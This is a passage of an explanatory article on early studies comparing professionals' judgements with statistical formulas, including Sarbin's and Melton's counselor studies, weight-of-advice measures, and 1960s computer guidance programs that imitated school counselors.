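# Early experiments on whether professionals override or follow computer forecasts

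## The question and the three kinds of experiment that test it

A college counselor interviews a new student in September, reads her file and expects her to pass the first year. A formula fitted to earlier students' records gives the student a poor chance, because 40 of every 100 with her school rank and test score passed. The counselor has to write down one forecast. Since the late 1920s, and with computers since the 1960s, researchers have compared forecasts like these with the judgement of counselors, psychologists, doctors and parole board members to find out which is more accurate. Some also wanted to know whether professionals who are given a forecast follow it too readily, overrule it too often, or expect too much of the people they judge.

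The counselor's forecast is a clinical judgement, a prediction that a person makes by combining information in their head. The term covers a dean or a parole board as well as anyone who works in a clinic. The formula's forecast is a statistical (or actuarial) prediction, the output of a fixed rule, table or equation derived from past cases with known outcomes. The two differ only in how the information is combined. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, illustrate this with a 1941 scale for forecasting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. Many of its 30 items were psychiatrists' own impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, but adding them up by a fixed rule made the result a statistical prediction. The scale correctly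 classified 85 per cent of the patients who did not improve, compared with 49 per cent for the psychiatric staff, who discussed the same patients in conference.

### How past cases become a forecast

A regression equation is a weighted sum. The researcher takes a past class whose grades are on record, lists what the college had on file for each student at the start, and finds the weights that bring the sum closest to the grades the students went on to earn. With invented numbers, the result might be:

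predicted average = 0.4 + 0.02 × school rank + 0.01 × test score

Here rank and score are percentiles, and grades are on a scale where a C is 2 and an A is 4. A student at the 50th percentile of her school and the 40th on the test gets 0.4 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.8, just below a C. An experience table uses no weights. It sorts past students into groups by rank and score and lists the share of each group that passed. The counselor finds the new student's group and sees that 40 in 100 of its students passed.

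Either kind of formula can look better than it is. The weights that best fit one class also fit chance features of that class, which the next class won't share. The remedy is cross-validation, which means testing the formula on new cases that its makers did not use to build it. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book started most of the later argument, described a typical loss of accuracy in a study of social casework, excerpted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. An index built on ratings of first interviews correlated 0.62 with clients' later progress in the original sample (1 would be a perfect match, 0 none at all), but only 0.52 in 47 new cases. It still did far better than the skilled judges who had supplied the ratings, who did no better than chance when they predicted progress in their heads from the same interviews.

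A researcher can also avoid the problem by not fitting weights. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied some 3,000 men on parole from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and type of crime, and counted how many pointed to success and how many to failure. Grove and Meehl point out that with no fitted weights and so many cases, his results would have needed little correction on a fresh sample.

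### Meehl's question and the broken leg

Meehl taught at the University of Minnesota and also practised psychotherapy. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* he gathered 16 to 20 comparisons of professionals with formulas, depending on how strictly one counts, including Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study of counselors at Minnesota. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professional or better. Meehl heavily qualified this result, noting that often nobody had recorded how skilled the professionals were and that some of the equations had never been tested on new cases. Nearly all the studies dealt with predicting one of three things: success in schooling or training, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. Meehl thought Sarbin's sweeping conclusion in favour of statistics was premature.

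The book still alarmed clinicians, and it prompted new comparisons. By 1996 Grove and Meehl had counted 136 studies published since the 1920s, only eight of which clearly favoured the professionals. Many opponents argued that good practitioners use both methods, so there was nothing to fight about. Grove and Meehl answer with the case of Jones, an applicant to dental school. An equation predicts that he will do well, while the admissions committee, using the same file, expects him to struggle. The school can't both admit and reject him. Both methods can help people work out what matters, but when they give different predictions for an applicant, somebody has to choose between them.

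Other critics objected that statistics describe groups, while a counselor deals with one unique person. Grove and Meehl compare this to a physician who recommends an operation but, when asked how often it works, tells the patient not to care about percentages because the patient is an individual, an answer nobody would accept. They concede a real difficulty, though, because the same person belongs to many groups with different success rates, and someone has to decide which group's rate to use.

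Meehl took up a similar difficulty in his 1957 article "When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?" His best-known example is a man who goes to the movies almost every week. A formula based on his habits gives a high probability that he will go this week too, but the forecaster then learns that he has just broken his leg. Following Meehl, later researchers used "broken-leg case" to mean one in which it is right to overrule the formula because of a rare, decisive fact that the formula does not include. Meehl's answer was that we should overrule a formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom.

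The example is persuasive because anyone can check the fact, its consequence is nearly certain, and it is too rare for the people who built the formula to have had enough cases to weigh it. A counselor's sense that a student is "really motivated" has none of these advantages. Many students seem motivated, some of them fail, and motivation has probably already affected the school grades in the equation.

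Reversing a formula's forecasts improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong about more than half of the reversed cases. Suppose a pass-or-fail formula is right about 70 students in 100, and a counselor reverses its forecast for 20 of the 100. Each reversal either corrects a mistake or creates one. If the formula was right about 12 of those 20, the counselor corrects 8 forecasts and makes 12 wrong, so the number of correct forecasts falls to 66. If it was right about only 6 of them, the number rises to 78. When a formula is usually right, it is hard to find a group of cases where it is wrong more often than not.

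The psychologist Robyn Dawes once looked for "broken legs", rare facts that justify overriding a formula, among applicants to the graduate programme in psychology at Oregon. His department had decided to screen out applicants below a cut-off on grades and test scores. Dawes secretly passed on to the admissions committee anyone below the cut-off who seemed to have a particular strength not reflected in those numbers (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993, *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*). His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, an applicant above the cut-off had a comparable strength. The test used the committee's ratings and not the students' later success, so it doesn't prove that the rejected applicants would have done badly. It does suggest that many strengths that look like broken legs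 are fairly common.

### Three designs

In a separate-prediction study, a person and a formula predict the same cases, and the person does not see the formula's answer. Burgess's work on parole is an early example, because prison psychiatrists had also judged the men. Two of the psychiatrists were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time when they predicted success, compared with 76 per cent for Burgess's formula, a simple count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the count. But the psychiatrists could also call a man doubtful, while the count had to predict success or failure for everyone. Nobody knows how many hard cases the psychiatrists avoided that way, and Grove and Meehl left comparisons with this flaw out of their tally.

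As Dawes and his colleagues restate Meehl's rules for a fair comparison, the professional and the formula should work from the same data, and the formula should not benefit from a chance fit to the sample it was built on. Researchers have often broken the first rule, usually by giving the professional an interview as well as all the data in the formula. The extra information can't explain a win for the formula, but it may explain a win for the professional, rather than any skill in weighing it. Dawes and his colleagues cite a 1989 study in which a hospital specialist who had examined the patients beat an intensive-care scoring system called APACHE-II. A later version of the system did better than this kind of judgement.

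A well-run separate-prediction study can establish which method is more accurate and whether either errs in a particular direction. It can't show whether professionals defer to a forecast or overrule it, because they had no forecast in front of them. Many of the famous results come from studies of this kind, so when a counselor in one of them predicts worse than an equation, that doesn't mean she ignored it.

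An override study shows professionals a forecast, lets them depart from it, and scores their final judgement against the outcome. A final judgement that differs from the forecast is an override. Whether overrides helped depends on whether the final judgement is compared with the forecast alone or with the professional's unaided judgement. In one study in Meehl's review, Melton had fourteen counselors forecast the grades of 543 freshmen. Counselors who knew the equation's prediction still tended to do worse than the equation alone, though the difference was only borderline significant. But the poorer forecasters among them caught up with the good ones once they could use the actuarial table. Seeing a forecast can therefore improve a professional's judgement even when the professional's changes make the forecast less accurate, so a study that reports only one of the two comparisons is incomplete.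 Dawes and his co-authors looked at the few settings where researchers had let people "improve" on a model's output, and found that the combination did worse than the model alone.

In an override study, professionals who overrule too much make final judgements that are less accurate than the untouched forecast. Over-deference, which means following a forecast despite having good reason to reject it, is harder to detect. A professional who goes along with a wrong forecast may have had no such reason, because the file may have held no warning. To find over-deference, the experimenter needs cases in which the reason is plainly there, for example because the file contains a broken leg or because the experimenter has planted an error that the rest of the file contradicts. Agreement is also ambiguous, since a counselor who gives the same 40 in 100 as the formula may have followed it or may have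 thought 40 from the start.

A varied-forecast study removes that ambiguity. Different professionals get the same case with different forecasts, ideally assigned at random. Since nothing else differs, the gap between their judgements measures the forecast's influence. Suppose one group of counselors reads a student's file with a forecast of 40, another group reads it with a forecast of 70, and their average estimates are 55 and 64. The 30-point difference in the forecasts has moved the judgements by 9 points, or three tenths as much. The design doesn't require outcomes, so it is cheap to run, but without them nobody can tell whether the counselors should have moved more or less, or whether either group was too hopeful.

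Forecasts are harder to judge in real work than in any of the three kinds of experiment, because professionals act on what they expect and can change the outcome. If a counselor believes a forecast that a student will fail and arranges tutoring, the student may pass, and the forecast is then counted as a mistake. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied a present-day version of the counselor's situation at Georgia State University, where advisors could see a computer's estimate of each student's academic risk and the students could not. The university had randomly assigned 1,037 students to intensive or ordinary advising, and the intensive programme raised the graduation rate by 7 per cent after six years. Georgia State was the only one of eleven institutions in the trial with a significant benefit. From the advisors' logs, the researchers estimate that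 two out of three of the advisors' interventions plausibly drew on facts the computer lacked, such as money troubles or a student's career plans. But the researchers didn't have the risk estimates, and the advisors had recorded what they did for each student, not what they predicted. The study therefore gives some evidence that advisors hold useful private knowledge, but none on how often they overruled the computer or whether they were right to.

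### Measuring optimism and influence

In these experiments, predictions are optimistic if they are on average more favourable than the actual outcomes. The measure is the average signed error, which is the mean of each prediction minus its actual outcome, with plus and minus signs kept. If a counselor forecasts grade averages of 2.5, 2.8 and 2.0 for three students who go on to earn 2.1, 2.9 and 1.5, the errors are +0.4, −0.1 and +0.5, and the mean is about +0.27, which is optimistic. Because the signs are kept, large errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a counselor can be inaccurate without being optimistic.

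To tell whether counselors are too hopeful, we have to compare their forecasts with outcomes, not just with the formula's forecasts. If counselors expect 60 students in 100 to pass, the formula expects 50, and 60 pass, then the formula was pessimistic and the counselors were right. Melton had the outcomes, and they showed that his counselors did overestimate their students' grades.

For influence, the usual yardstick is the weight of advice, which *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) describes as the most common measure in research on advice. It is the share of the distance from one's first estimate to the advice that one moves after seeing it:

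weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose the counselor first estimates the student's chance of passing at 60 in 100, then sees the formula's estimate of 40, and settles on 55. She has moved a quarter of the way toward the formula's estimate, so the weight she gave the advice is (55 − 60) / (40 − 60) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

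Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, shows the procedure at its simplest. Thirty students guessed the dates of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, then saw another student's guess and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. On average they gave the other student's guess a weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 gave it less weight than their own. Students who knew more changed their answers less, and everyone gave advice less weight the further it was from their own first answer. Two guesses from similar students deserve roughly equal weight, so most students made their answers less accurate than they could have been. Students guessing dates are in a different position from a doctor using a diagnostic program, but Yaniv cites earlier work in which people combining their own forecasts with statistical ones also favoured their own.

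The weight is negative when someone moves away from the advice and above 1 when someone overshoots it. It also becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns. If the formula had given 59 instead of 40 and the counselor had still ended at 55, her weight would be 5.

A low weight on the formula isn't always a mistake. If the student's true chance is 40 percent, as the formula predicts, the counselor's final forecast of 55 is 15 points too high and she should have moved further. If the interview revealed something relevant that the formula missed and the true chance is 60 percent, her first forecast was right and moving to 55 made it worse.

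## School counselors and a formula predict the same students' grades

The best-known comparison of school counselors with a formula is Theodore Sarbin's study, published in 1943, of 162 freshmen (73 men and 89 women) who entered the University of Minnesota's arts college in the autumn of 1939. Sarbin obtained separate forecasts of each student's first-quarter grades from a counselor and a regression equation, then compared both with the grades the student earned.

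A clerk made the statistical forecasts by entering each student's high school percentile rank and college aptitude test score into the equation. The equation's weights came from an earlier group of students, so the 1939 class served as a cross-validation. Five counselors in the university's Student Counseling Bureau made the clinical forecasts. Four had doctorates, and all had considerable experience counseling students. For each student, one of the five predicted grades on an eight-point scale.

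The counselors had far more information than the clerk. Their files held the same two numbers, plus further aptitude and achievement tests, a vocational interest test, a personality inventory and a preliminary interviewer's notes. Each student had also filled in an eight-page form covering topics such as siblings, hobbies, the magazines and books at home, and whether there was a quiet place to study. The counselor read all this and then interviewed the student before classes began.

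The counselors and the equation predicted the women's grades about equally well, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.70 between forecasts and grades. For the men, the equation did better, with a correlation of 0.45 compared with 0.35 for the counselors. Pollock copies these correlations from Meehl's 1954 book. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in grades associated with the forecasts, which for the men is about 12 per cent for the counselors and 20 per cent for the equation. Grove and Meehl therefore put the equation's advantage for the men at 8 per cent of the variance.

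An 8-point advantage is smaller than it sounds. Compared with guessing the class average for every man, forecasts that correlate 0.45 with grades can reduce the typical error by about 11 per cent, and forecasts that correlate 0.35 can reduce it by about 6 per cent. For the women, either method could reduce it by almost 30 per cent. Accuracy differed much more between men and women than between the counselors and the equation.

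Meehl wrote in 1954 that there was no significant difference between the methods in this study, but in 1996 he and Grove called the difference for men significant. The earlier reading looks safer. With only 73 men, the gap between 0.35 and 0.45 would be significant at the 5 per cent level on a standard test only if the counselors' and the equation's forecasts correlated about 0.9 with each other. The counselors would then have been giving nearly the same forecasts as the equation, despite the interview and the eight-page form.

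Grove and Meehl tallied 136 studies by the size of the difference between formula and professional, not by statistical significance. They converted each result to a common scale, took the median difference within each study, and counted it for one side only if it reached 0.1, roughly the distance between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. Sarbin's equation beat the counselors by 0.12 for men and 0.02 for women. The median is 0.07, so the study counts as a tie. Of the 136 studies, 64 were ties and another 64 favoured the formula.

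Grove and Meehl argue that a tie in accuracy should count in the formula's favor because the formula is usually cheaper. Meehl had made the point more sharply in 1986, in a passage Pollock excerpts. He wrote that it was not sound ethical practice to forecast something important about a college student by an inefficient method and charge ten times as much for it, however much "warmer, and cuddlier" it felt. The argument is strong when the interview is held to produce the forecast, as in selecting applicants, but weaker for counselors, who would want to meet a new student anyway to help with choosing courses or to hear about problems at home. The counselor's forecast then costs almost nothing extra, though that is no reason to prefer it to the formula's.

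### Were the counselors too hopeful?

Sarbin's correlations can't show whether the counselors were too optimistic. A correlation measures how closely forecasts rise and fall with grades, so it would stay the same if a counselor raised every forecast by half a grade point. That optimism would appear only in the signed errors, the forecasts minus the actual grades.

Melton did look for optimism in his study of fourteen counselors. In one part of the study, the counselors knew the equation's prediction. The rest was much like Sarbin's study, with the counselors and the equation making separate predictions. The equation again used high school rank and an aptitude test, with weights from a previous class. The counselors had those two numbers, an English test, a checklist of personal problems and a four-page personal inventory. They interviewed each student for 45 minutes to an hour and wrote down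 their forecast immediately afterward. They were graduate students in psychology or educational psychology, with less experience than Sarbin's counselors, and they predicted each student's grade average for the whole first year.

On average, the counselors' forecasts were further from the actual grades than the equation's, and the difference was significant. The counselors' forecasts were also too high. This is a separate finding because Melton measured accuracy by average absolute error, which ignores whether a forecast is too high or too low. An example with five invented students shows how much average absolute error can differ from average overestimation.

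| Student | Grade average earned | Counselor's forecast | Counselor's error | Formula's forecast | Formula's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.6 | +0.6 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.3 | +0.3 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| C | 1.5 | 2.1 | +0.6 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| D | 2.5 | 2.8 | +0.3 | 2.1 | −0.4 |
| E | 1.0 | 1.7 | +0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Average signed error | | | +0.5 | | 0.0 |
| Average absolute error | | | 0.5 | | 0.4 |

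The formula's errors cancel out, but its average absolute error is still 0.4. The counselor's forecast is too high for every student and her average absolute error is 0.5, so she does worse by Melton's measure. But she ranks the five students correctly, which the formula does not. Her forecasts correlate 0.99 with the grades, compared with 0.77 for the formula, so she does much better by Sarbin's measure. If she lowered every forecast by half a point, her average absolute error would drop to 0.16.

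Melton's counselors might have predicted less accurately than the equation partly, or even wholly, because they were too optimistic. The remedy would then be to lower every predicted grade by the same amount. Sarbin's results make it unlikely that optimism was the only reason, because his measure ignores any optimism that applies equally to all students, and his counselors still did no better than the equation. Correcting for optimism would probably have brought Melton's counselors closer to the equation's accuracy, but not above it.

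The usual method of fitting a regression equation makes its average signed error exactly zero for the students whose records were used to fit it. The equation will overpredict later students' grades on average only if they earn lower grades than earlier students with the same rank and score, perhaps because the college has started to grade more harshly. A counselor working from memory has no such correction, and if she rarely hears how her students did, she may never discover that her forecasts are too high.

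Meehl reports that Melton's counselors tended to overestimate grades, but not by how much. The counselors were trainees, and each had just spent up to an hour with the student they were judging. Experienced counselors, or counselors who worked only from a student's file, might be less optimistic.

### Whether some counselors can beat the formula

Sarbin pooled the forecasts of five counselors, which may have made them look slightly worse than they were. If one counselor usually gives higher ratings than another, her weak students can get better forecasts than her colleague's strong students. This lowers the pooled correlation even if each counselor ranks her own students well. Pooling also hides any counselor who is unusually good. Meehl complained that the clinician in this research was "a shadowy figure", and that only five of the studies in his review had assessed clinicians individually.

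The fourteen counselors in Melton's study differed significantly in their average error. Eleven were less accurate than the equation. The other three were more accurate, but none significantly so. If each counselor had had an even chance of beating the equation, three or fewer would have done so only about 3 times in 100.

Professionals did better in a small study at Harvard. In 1936 Henry Chauncey, who later became president of the Educational Testing Service, took a random sample of 100 entering freshmen and had three members of the freshman dean's office independently predict their first-year grades at the start of the year. The deans had the equation's two inputs, high school rank and College Board examination scores, as well as letters of recommendation, a list of each student's activities and his statement of why he wanted to come to Harvard. This was another study in which the professionals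 and the equation made separate predictions. The three deans' predictions and the equation's all had correlations with grades in the 0.60s, and the equation ranked second, behind one of the deans.

That dean may have had real skill, but the gap was too small to be significant with 100 students, and when four forecasters are about equally good, one will still come first by chance. Meehl thought it would take a study over several years to separate a consistently good clinician from "the momentarily luckiest fellow" in a group of mediocre guessers. Even then, a college would have to identify its good forecasters in advance and give them the cases. Experience and training would not help much in finding them, because Grove and Meehl found that neither made much difference to how well professionals did against formulas.

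Researchers at Minnesota were still comparing counselors with formulas in the 1960s. Watley and Vance's 1964 report for the US Office of Education, which funded the work, was titled *Clinical versus actuarial prediction of college achievement and leadership activity* and covered students' leadership as well as their academic achievement. Four years later, Donivan Watley adapted the title of Meehl's 1957 article for his own paper, "Do counselors know when to use their heads instead of the formula?"

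Whether a counselor knows when to trust her own forecast over the formula's is a separate question from whether she is more accurate on average. She could do worse than the formula over a whole class and still be useful if she could pick out the students whose grades she would predict better. A direct test would ask her to mark those students before any grades came in. Suppose she marks 20 students, and her average absolute error for them is 0.3 while the formula's is 0.5. Then she knows when to rely on her own judgment, even if her forecasts for everyone else are poor. If the formula is also more accurate for those 20, her sense of when to trust herself is not a useful guide.

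The override part of Melton's study gives some indirect evidence that counselors could not tell which of the equation's predictions to change. They were free to keep the prediction for most students and change it only where they had good reason, but their final forecasts tended to be less accurate than the equation's. Counselors who adjusted nearly every forecast a little would also have produced this result, so they might have done better if told to change only a few.

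### Did the counselors lack their usual information?

The counselors in Sarbin's and Melton's studies interviewed the students and had every number the equation used, along with a good deal that it didn't, so the researchers hadn't taken away the information counselors rely on. In most of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, the professionals also had more information than the formula, and in none did they have less.

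Sarbin's files may also have held more information than counselors in ordinary schools had. In *An Actuarial Study of the Relationship of Grades Earned*, a thesis at South Dakota State University, Hampton described how counselors at one school mentally combined various facts about a student to estimate the chances of success at a given college. These estimates were "guesses or hunches", and Hampton set out to replace them with statistical tools.

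Extra information didn't help much in graduate admissions either. Dawes published a comparison in 1971 of separate predictions of success in graduate school. An admissions committee with extensive files predicted less well than single numbers such as the applicant's grade average. The statistical method could also have removed 55 per cent of the applicants whom the committee rejected, without losing anyone it accepted, so for many applicants the rest of the file had no effect on the decision.

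Dawes and colleagues suggest why a fuller file may add so little. They mention that irrelevant facts can distract people, and they also describe studies that split a person's judgements into a weighted sum of the facts in the file, random inconsistency, and a consistent remainder that might reflect intuition or an eye for unusual combinations. These studies repeatedly found that only the weighted sum was related to what later happened. If that holds for counselors, any special feel for the student contributes nothing to the forecast, and inconsistency makes it worse. But this kind of analysis needs information that researchers can code as numbers, so it's a less certain guide to what a counselor picks up in conversation. The interview was the main thing Sarbin's counselors had that the equation could not use.

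A better version of the objection is that counselors normally go on seeing students after the year starts, and can learn of things that hadn't happened by September, such as a student running out of money or falling ill in November. The advisors at Georgia State who intervened over money troubles were acting on information of this kind. Sarbin's counselors made their forecasts before classes began, and the Harvard deans made theirs at the start of the year. Among Sarbin's men, about four fifths of the variation in grades was unrelated to the equation's forecasts, and even more was unrelated to the counselors', so later events could have mattered a lot. His study shows that counselors with a full file and one interview could not beat an equation using two numbers at the start of the year, but it doesn't show how they would compare in November, when they would know more and an equation could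 include the first midterm grades.

Sarbin's and Melton's counselors also did not normally have a record of how earlier students with the same rank and test score had done. Melton's poorer forecasters may have needed this record more than further facts about each student, since they forecast as well as the good ones once they had the actuarial table.

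## A computer that imitated a school counselor

The equations that Sarbin and Melton tested took their weights from the grades of earlier students. In 1965 John Cogswell, D. P. Estavan and their colleagues at the System Development Corporation (SDC), a California company that also designed military computer systems, wrote a program that took its rules from a school counselor instead. They wanted a computer to read a student's record, judge the student's prospects and discuss the student's plan for high school courses, as a counselor would. Loughary, Friesen and Hurst described the system in a 1966 article, "Autocoun". The vocational psychologist Donald Super, whose own guidance system came a few years later, described the SDC work as the first of its kind (Super (1970), in *Using Computers in Guidance*).

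### Turning a counselor's reading into rules

SDC divided the counselor's job into two parts, appraising the student's record before the interview and conducting the interview itself. For the appraisal, a Philco 2000 computer took in a student's grades, test scores and biographical details, applied rules that the researchers had inferred from a counselor's decisions, and printed statements evaluating the student. *The design of a man-machine counseling system* (Cogswell, 1966) also describes the automated interview, which reviewed the student's progress, collected the student's comments, reacted to his or her plans and helped fill in a course schedule.

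The researchers based the program on one successful counselor rather than on a theory of good counseling. Romaniuk and Maguire (1970) followed their example at the University of Alberta and describe in *Computer Assisted Guidance* how they extracted a counselor's rules. They gave a high school counselor the ninth-grade records of five invented students and asked him to think aloud as he read them, then to plan tenth-grade courses for each. Using invented students let them interrupt him whenever a step was unclear, which they thought would be unfair to a real student. They taped and transcribed what he said, drew a flowchart of his rules, and wrote the program from the flowchart. The counselor checked the program, a few ninth-graders tried it, and Romaniuk and Maguire made changes. The programming took about 25 hours.

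In an invented example, a rule from such a flowchart might tell the program to print that a student will probably struggle with academic mathematics if his mathematics mark is below 50 and his aptitude score is in the bottom quarter. The program applies its rules as mechanically as an equation, but its forecasts are not statistical predictions as defined earlier, because nobody derived the rules from past cases with known outcomes. If the counselor overestimates how well weak students will do, a program that copies him accurately will make the same error.

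The program may still forecast better than the counselor it imitates. It applies the same rules to the first and last files of the day, which a counselor probably doesn't. Removing that inconsistency should improve the forecasts if the rules are any good.

### The program and two counselors

SDC compared the program's appraisals and interviews with those of two school counselors. In this separate-prediction study, the program and the counselors judged the students independently, and the counselors did not revise the computer's forecasts. Price (1971), in *A Comparison of Computer and Counselor Effectiveness in Assisting High School Students*, summarises a 1965 study by Friesen that compared the computer with the "model" counselor, whom it imitated, and with a second counselor. Agreement with the model counselor shows that the program imitated him successfully. Agreement with the second is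 more interesting because it suggests that the program's rules were not just one man's habits.

Romaniuk and Maguire reported that the program did not differ significantly from the two counselors on three quarters of the appraisal statements. Friesen reported that the computer agreed with both counselors on about 75 per cent of the appraisal statements and about 65 per cent of the course selections.

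Neither the lack of significant differences nor the 75 per cent agreement is as reassuring as it sounds. Significant differences are hard to find in a small group. Suppose a counselor marks 3 of 20 students as potential dropouts, and the program marks the same 3 plus 4 more. The program's list is more than twice as long, but four disagreements would all go the same way by chance one time in eight, so the difference is not significant by a standard test. Agreement rates can also be high by chance. If two people each mark one student in ten at random, they will agree on about 82 students in 100, because neither marks most of them. To interpret the 75 per cent, we would also need to know how often the two counselors agreed with each other. If that was also about 75 per cent, the program was as close to them as they were to each other.

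The program's predictions differed from the counselors' mostly for weaker students. The program generally predicted lower future achievement than the counselors did for students with lower aptitude, and it predicted more dropouts.

In the interview, however, the program was more permissive than the counselors, and the counselors influenced students' plans more than the computer did. The program could expect little of a student and still let him plan what he liked, because the appraisal and the interview were separate tasks. A counselor who doubts a plan can look skeptical, ask about it again or suggest something easier, while the program could only give responses written in advance. This finding concerns advisers' influence on students, not how far a computer's forecast can influence a counselor.

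Many of the students were uneasy about the machine. Fifty-six per cent had reservations about the course plans they made with its help, compared with 20 per cent for plans made with a counselor. Only 20 per cent thought the computer could take account of everything that mattered. About a quarter were bothered that it never reassured them about their choices, and one student stopped the interview before making any plans. But some students preferred the computer because they thought it would keep their answers confidential.

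Romaniuk and Maguire give these percentages without the number of students. With 20 students in each group, a gap of 11 to 4, about the size SDC found, would only just have been significant at the 5 per cent level. Their summary also contains no later grades or graduation records. The study compared the program with the counselors but did not test how accurate the counselors were.

### Who was wrong about the weaker students?

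Whether the counselors were too optimistic about weaker students, and the program more accurate, depends on how many of those students actually dropped out. Suppose the counselors predicted that 8 of 40 weaker students would drop out and the program predicted 16. The program's total would be closer only if more than 12 dropped out.

| Students who later drop out | Counselors (expected 8) | Program (expected 16) |
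|---|---|---|
| 4 | too pessimistic | too pessimistic |
| 8 | right on average | too pessimistic |
| 12 | too optimistic | too pessimistic |
| 16 | too optimistic | right on average |
| 20 | too optimistic | too optimistic |

In every row, the program predicts 8 more dropouts than the counselors do, but the counselors underestimate dropouts in only three of the five. SDC's result gives the size and direction of the gap between the two predictions, and we need the actual number of dropouts to know which row applies.

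Melton's trainees were optimistic about college grades, which makes the lower rows somewhat more plausible, but dropping out of high school is a different outcome in a different population. The program's pessimistic forecasts are also weaker evidence than an equation's would be, because SDC had modelled the program on a counselor.

It is also puzzling that a program built to imitate a counselor made gloomier forecasts than counselors did. The way the rules were collected may explain this. A counselor who explains how he reads a record can easily say that a low mark or test score worries him. He may find it harder to explain why a particular weak student gives him hope, especially if his impression comes from a teacher's remark or a change in the pattern of marks. A program written from his explanations would then include more of his reasons for worry than his reasons for hope. The counselors'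 forecasts for weaker students would be more accurate than the program's if these hopeful impressions were usually sound, and less accurate if they were wishful.

Another possibility is that the second counselor was simply more hopeful than the first. Or counselors may have hesitated to call a student a potential dropout because they would keep seeing him at school. In that case, their written appraisals were more optimistic than their beliefs, and comparing only the appraisals would not reveal this.

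### Planning courses with and without a counselor

Two later studies tested whether students who planned their courses at a terminal ended up with worse plans than students who saw a counselor. They don't fit any of the three designs described at the start, because the computer and the counselors advised different students and neither study scored any forecasts.

In the Alberta study, a student sat at a terminal much like an electric typewriter, connected by telephone line to an IBM computer. The program typed out the student's Easter marks and asked about plans after high school. It then used a provincial survey to print a table of how earlier students with similar marks had fared, which the counselor could not easily have done from memory. This experience table was a statistical prediction, but it went to the student and not to a professional.

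In the published sample interview, the prediction did little to constrain the student. A boy with marks of 50 to 60 in his academic subjects said he wanted to go to a technical institute. The program told him that most of the institute's courses required a high school diploma, and that of students with marks like his, 90 per cent had completed grade 10, 63 per cent had completed grade 11 and 26 per cent had received a diploma. He chose a diploma programme. He then picked a mathematics course from the vocational pattern, although he had just read that students who wanted to go to technical school usually took a different one. A counselor would probably have commented, but the program only asked him to confirm the choice and moved on. Romaniuk and Maguire had deliberately left every decision to the student.

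The researchers randomly assigned 30 ninth-graders to either the computer or individual interviews with the high school counselor on whom they had modelled the program. About two weeks later, three judges rated the finished course plans on a five-point scale. They could see each student's marks but not the student's name or how the plan was made. The computer group's plans averaged 3.67 and the counselor group's 3.95, but the difference was not statistically significant.

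| Judge | Plans made with the computer | Plans made with the counselor |
|---|---|---|
| High school counselor | 3.87 | 4.53 |
| Supervisor of pupil personnel | 3.33 | 3.43 |
| Junior high school counselor | 3.83 | 3.90 |

Most of the gap comes from the high school counselor, who was rating plans that came out of his own interviews and may have recognised some of them despite the missing names. The other two judges saw almost no difference. The program used the counselor's rules, so if his preference was real, his interviews added something he approved of that the flowchart did not include. With so few students, his preference may equally have been due to chance.

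The study was too small to show that the two methods were equally good. The difference of 0.28 has a margin of error of about 0.55, calculated from the published variances, so the counselor's plans could have been better by 0.8 points, which is a lot on a five-point scale, or worse by a quarter of a point. The judges also complained that marks alone didn't give them enough information, and ratings based on little information are less likely to show a difference.

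On a questionnaire, all 15 students in the computer group said they would have liked the computer to tell them that their choices were correct, while only 5 of the 15 who saw the counselor wished that he had done so. SDC's students had also missed this reassurance. In each group, 12 students disagreed that they would rather have had the other kind of counselor, human or computer. Romaniuk and Maguire suspected that the computer's novelty contributed to its appeal.

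Price ran a larger and more careful version at Willowbrook High School, near Chicago. He chose 96 students at random, with equal numbers of boys and girls from three grades and from each quarter of the ability range, and assigned half to a computer and half to counselors. Computer sessions took about 20 minutes and counselor sessions 25 to 30. His program was less permissive than the one in Alberta. Friesen had recommended that such programs check prerequisites and refuse courses that didn't suit a student's achievement and aptitude, and Price says he adopted these recommendations.

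Price used four measures. Students took a test on course information and filled in a questionnaire about the session. Five counselors rated each student's choices without knowing whether a computer had helped make them. Price also counted the course changes students made over the next two months, giving the most weight to changes made because a student lacked the prerequisites. This count is the closest any of these studies came to measuring a real outcome, though it only shows whether a student's plan was still in place in April, not whether the student passed.

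Price found no significant difference on any of the four measures. To compare them, he rescaled each so that one unit equals the typical spread among similar students. On the counselors' ratings, the computer group scored 4.18 and the counselor group 4.38. On course changes, where a lower score is better, the computer group scored 0.58 and the counselor group 0.39. With 48 students in each group, the margin of error is about 0.4 on this scale, so a moderate advantage for the counselors is still possible.

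Price's results also bear on SDC's finding about weaker students. He found no sign that the gap between the two methods changed across the four ability groups, as it should have if computers served weaker students better or worse than counselors did. But this part of the study had 12 students for each method in each ability group, and it concerned the quality of plans. A program could be too pessimistic about weak students and still help them choose sensible courses.

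When a student's estimate of his abilities didn't match his grades and test scores, Super's own system, built with IBM, instead encouraged him to talk to his counselor. In the spring of 1969, 156 students at a high school in Montclair, New Jersey, used it. Two of the five counselors thought it had helped about half of their students who used it, and some counselors described students whose plans had become more realistic. But the counselors had agreed not to receive printouts on the students during the trial, so the trial also provides no evidence of how counselors treat a computer's assessment they have seen.

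### What counselors in Los Angeles asked for

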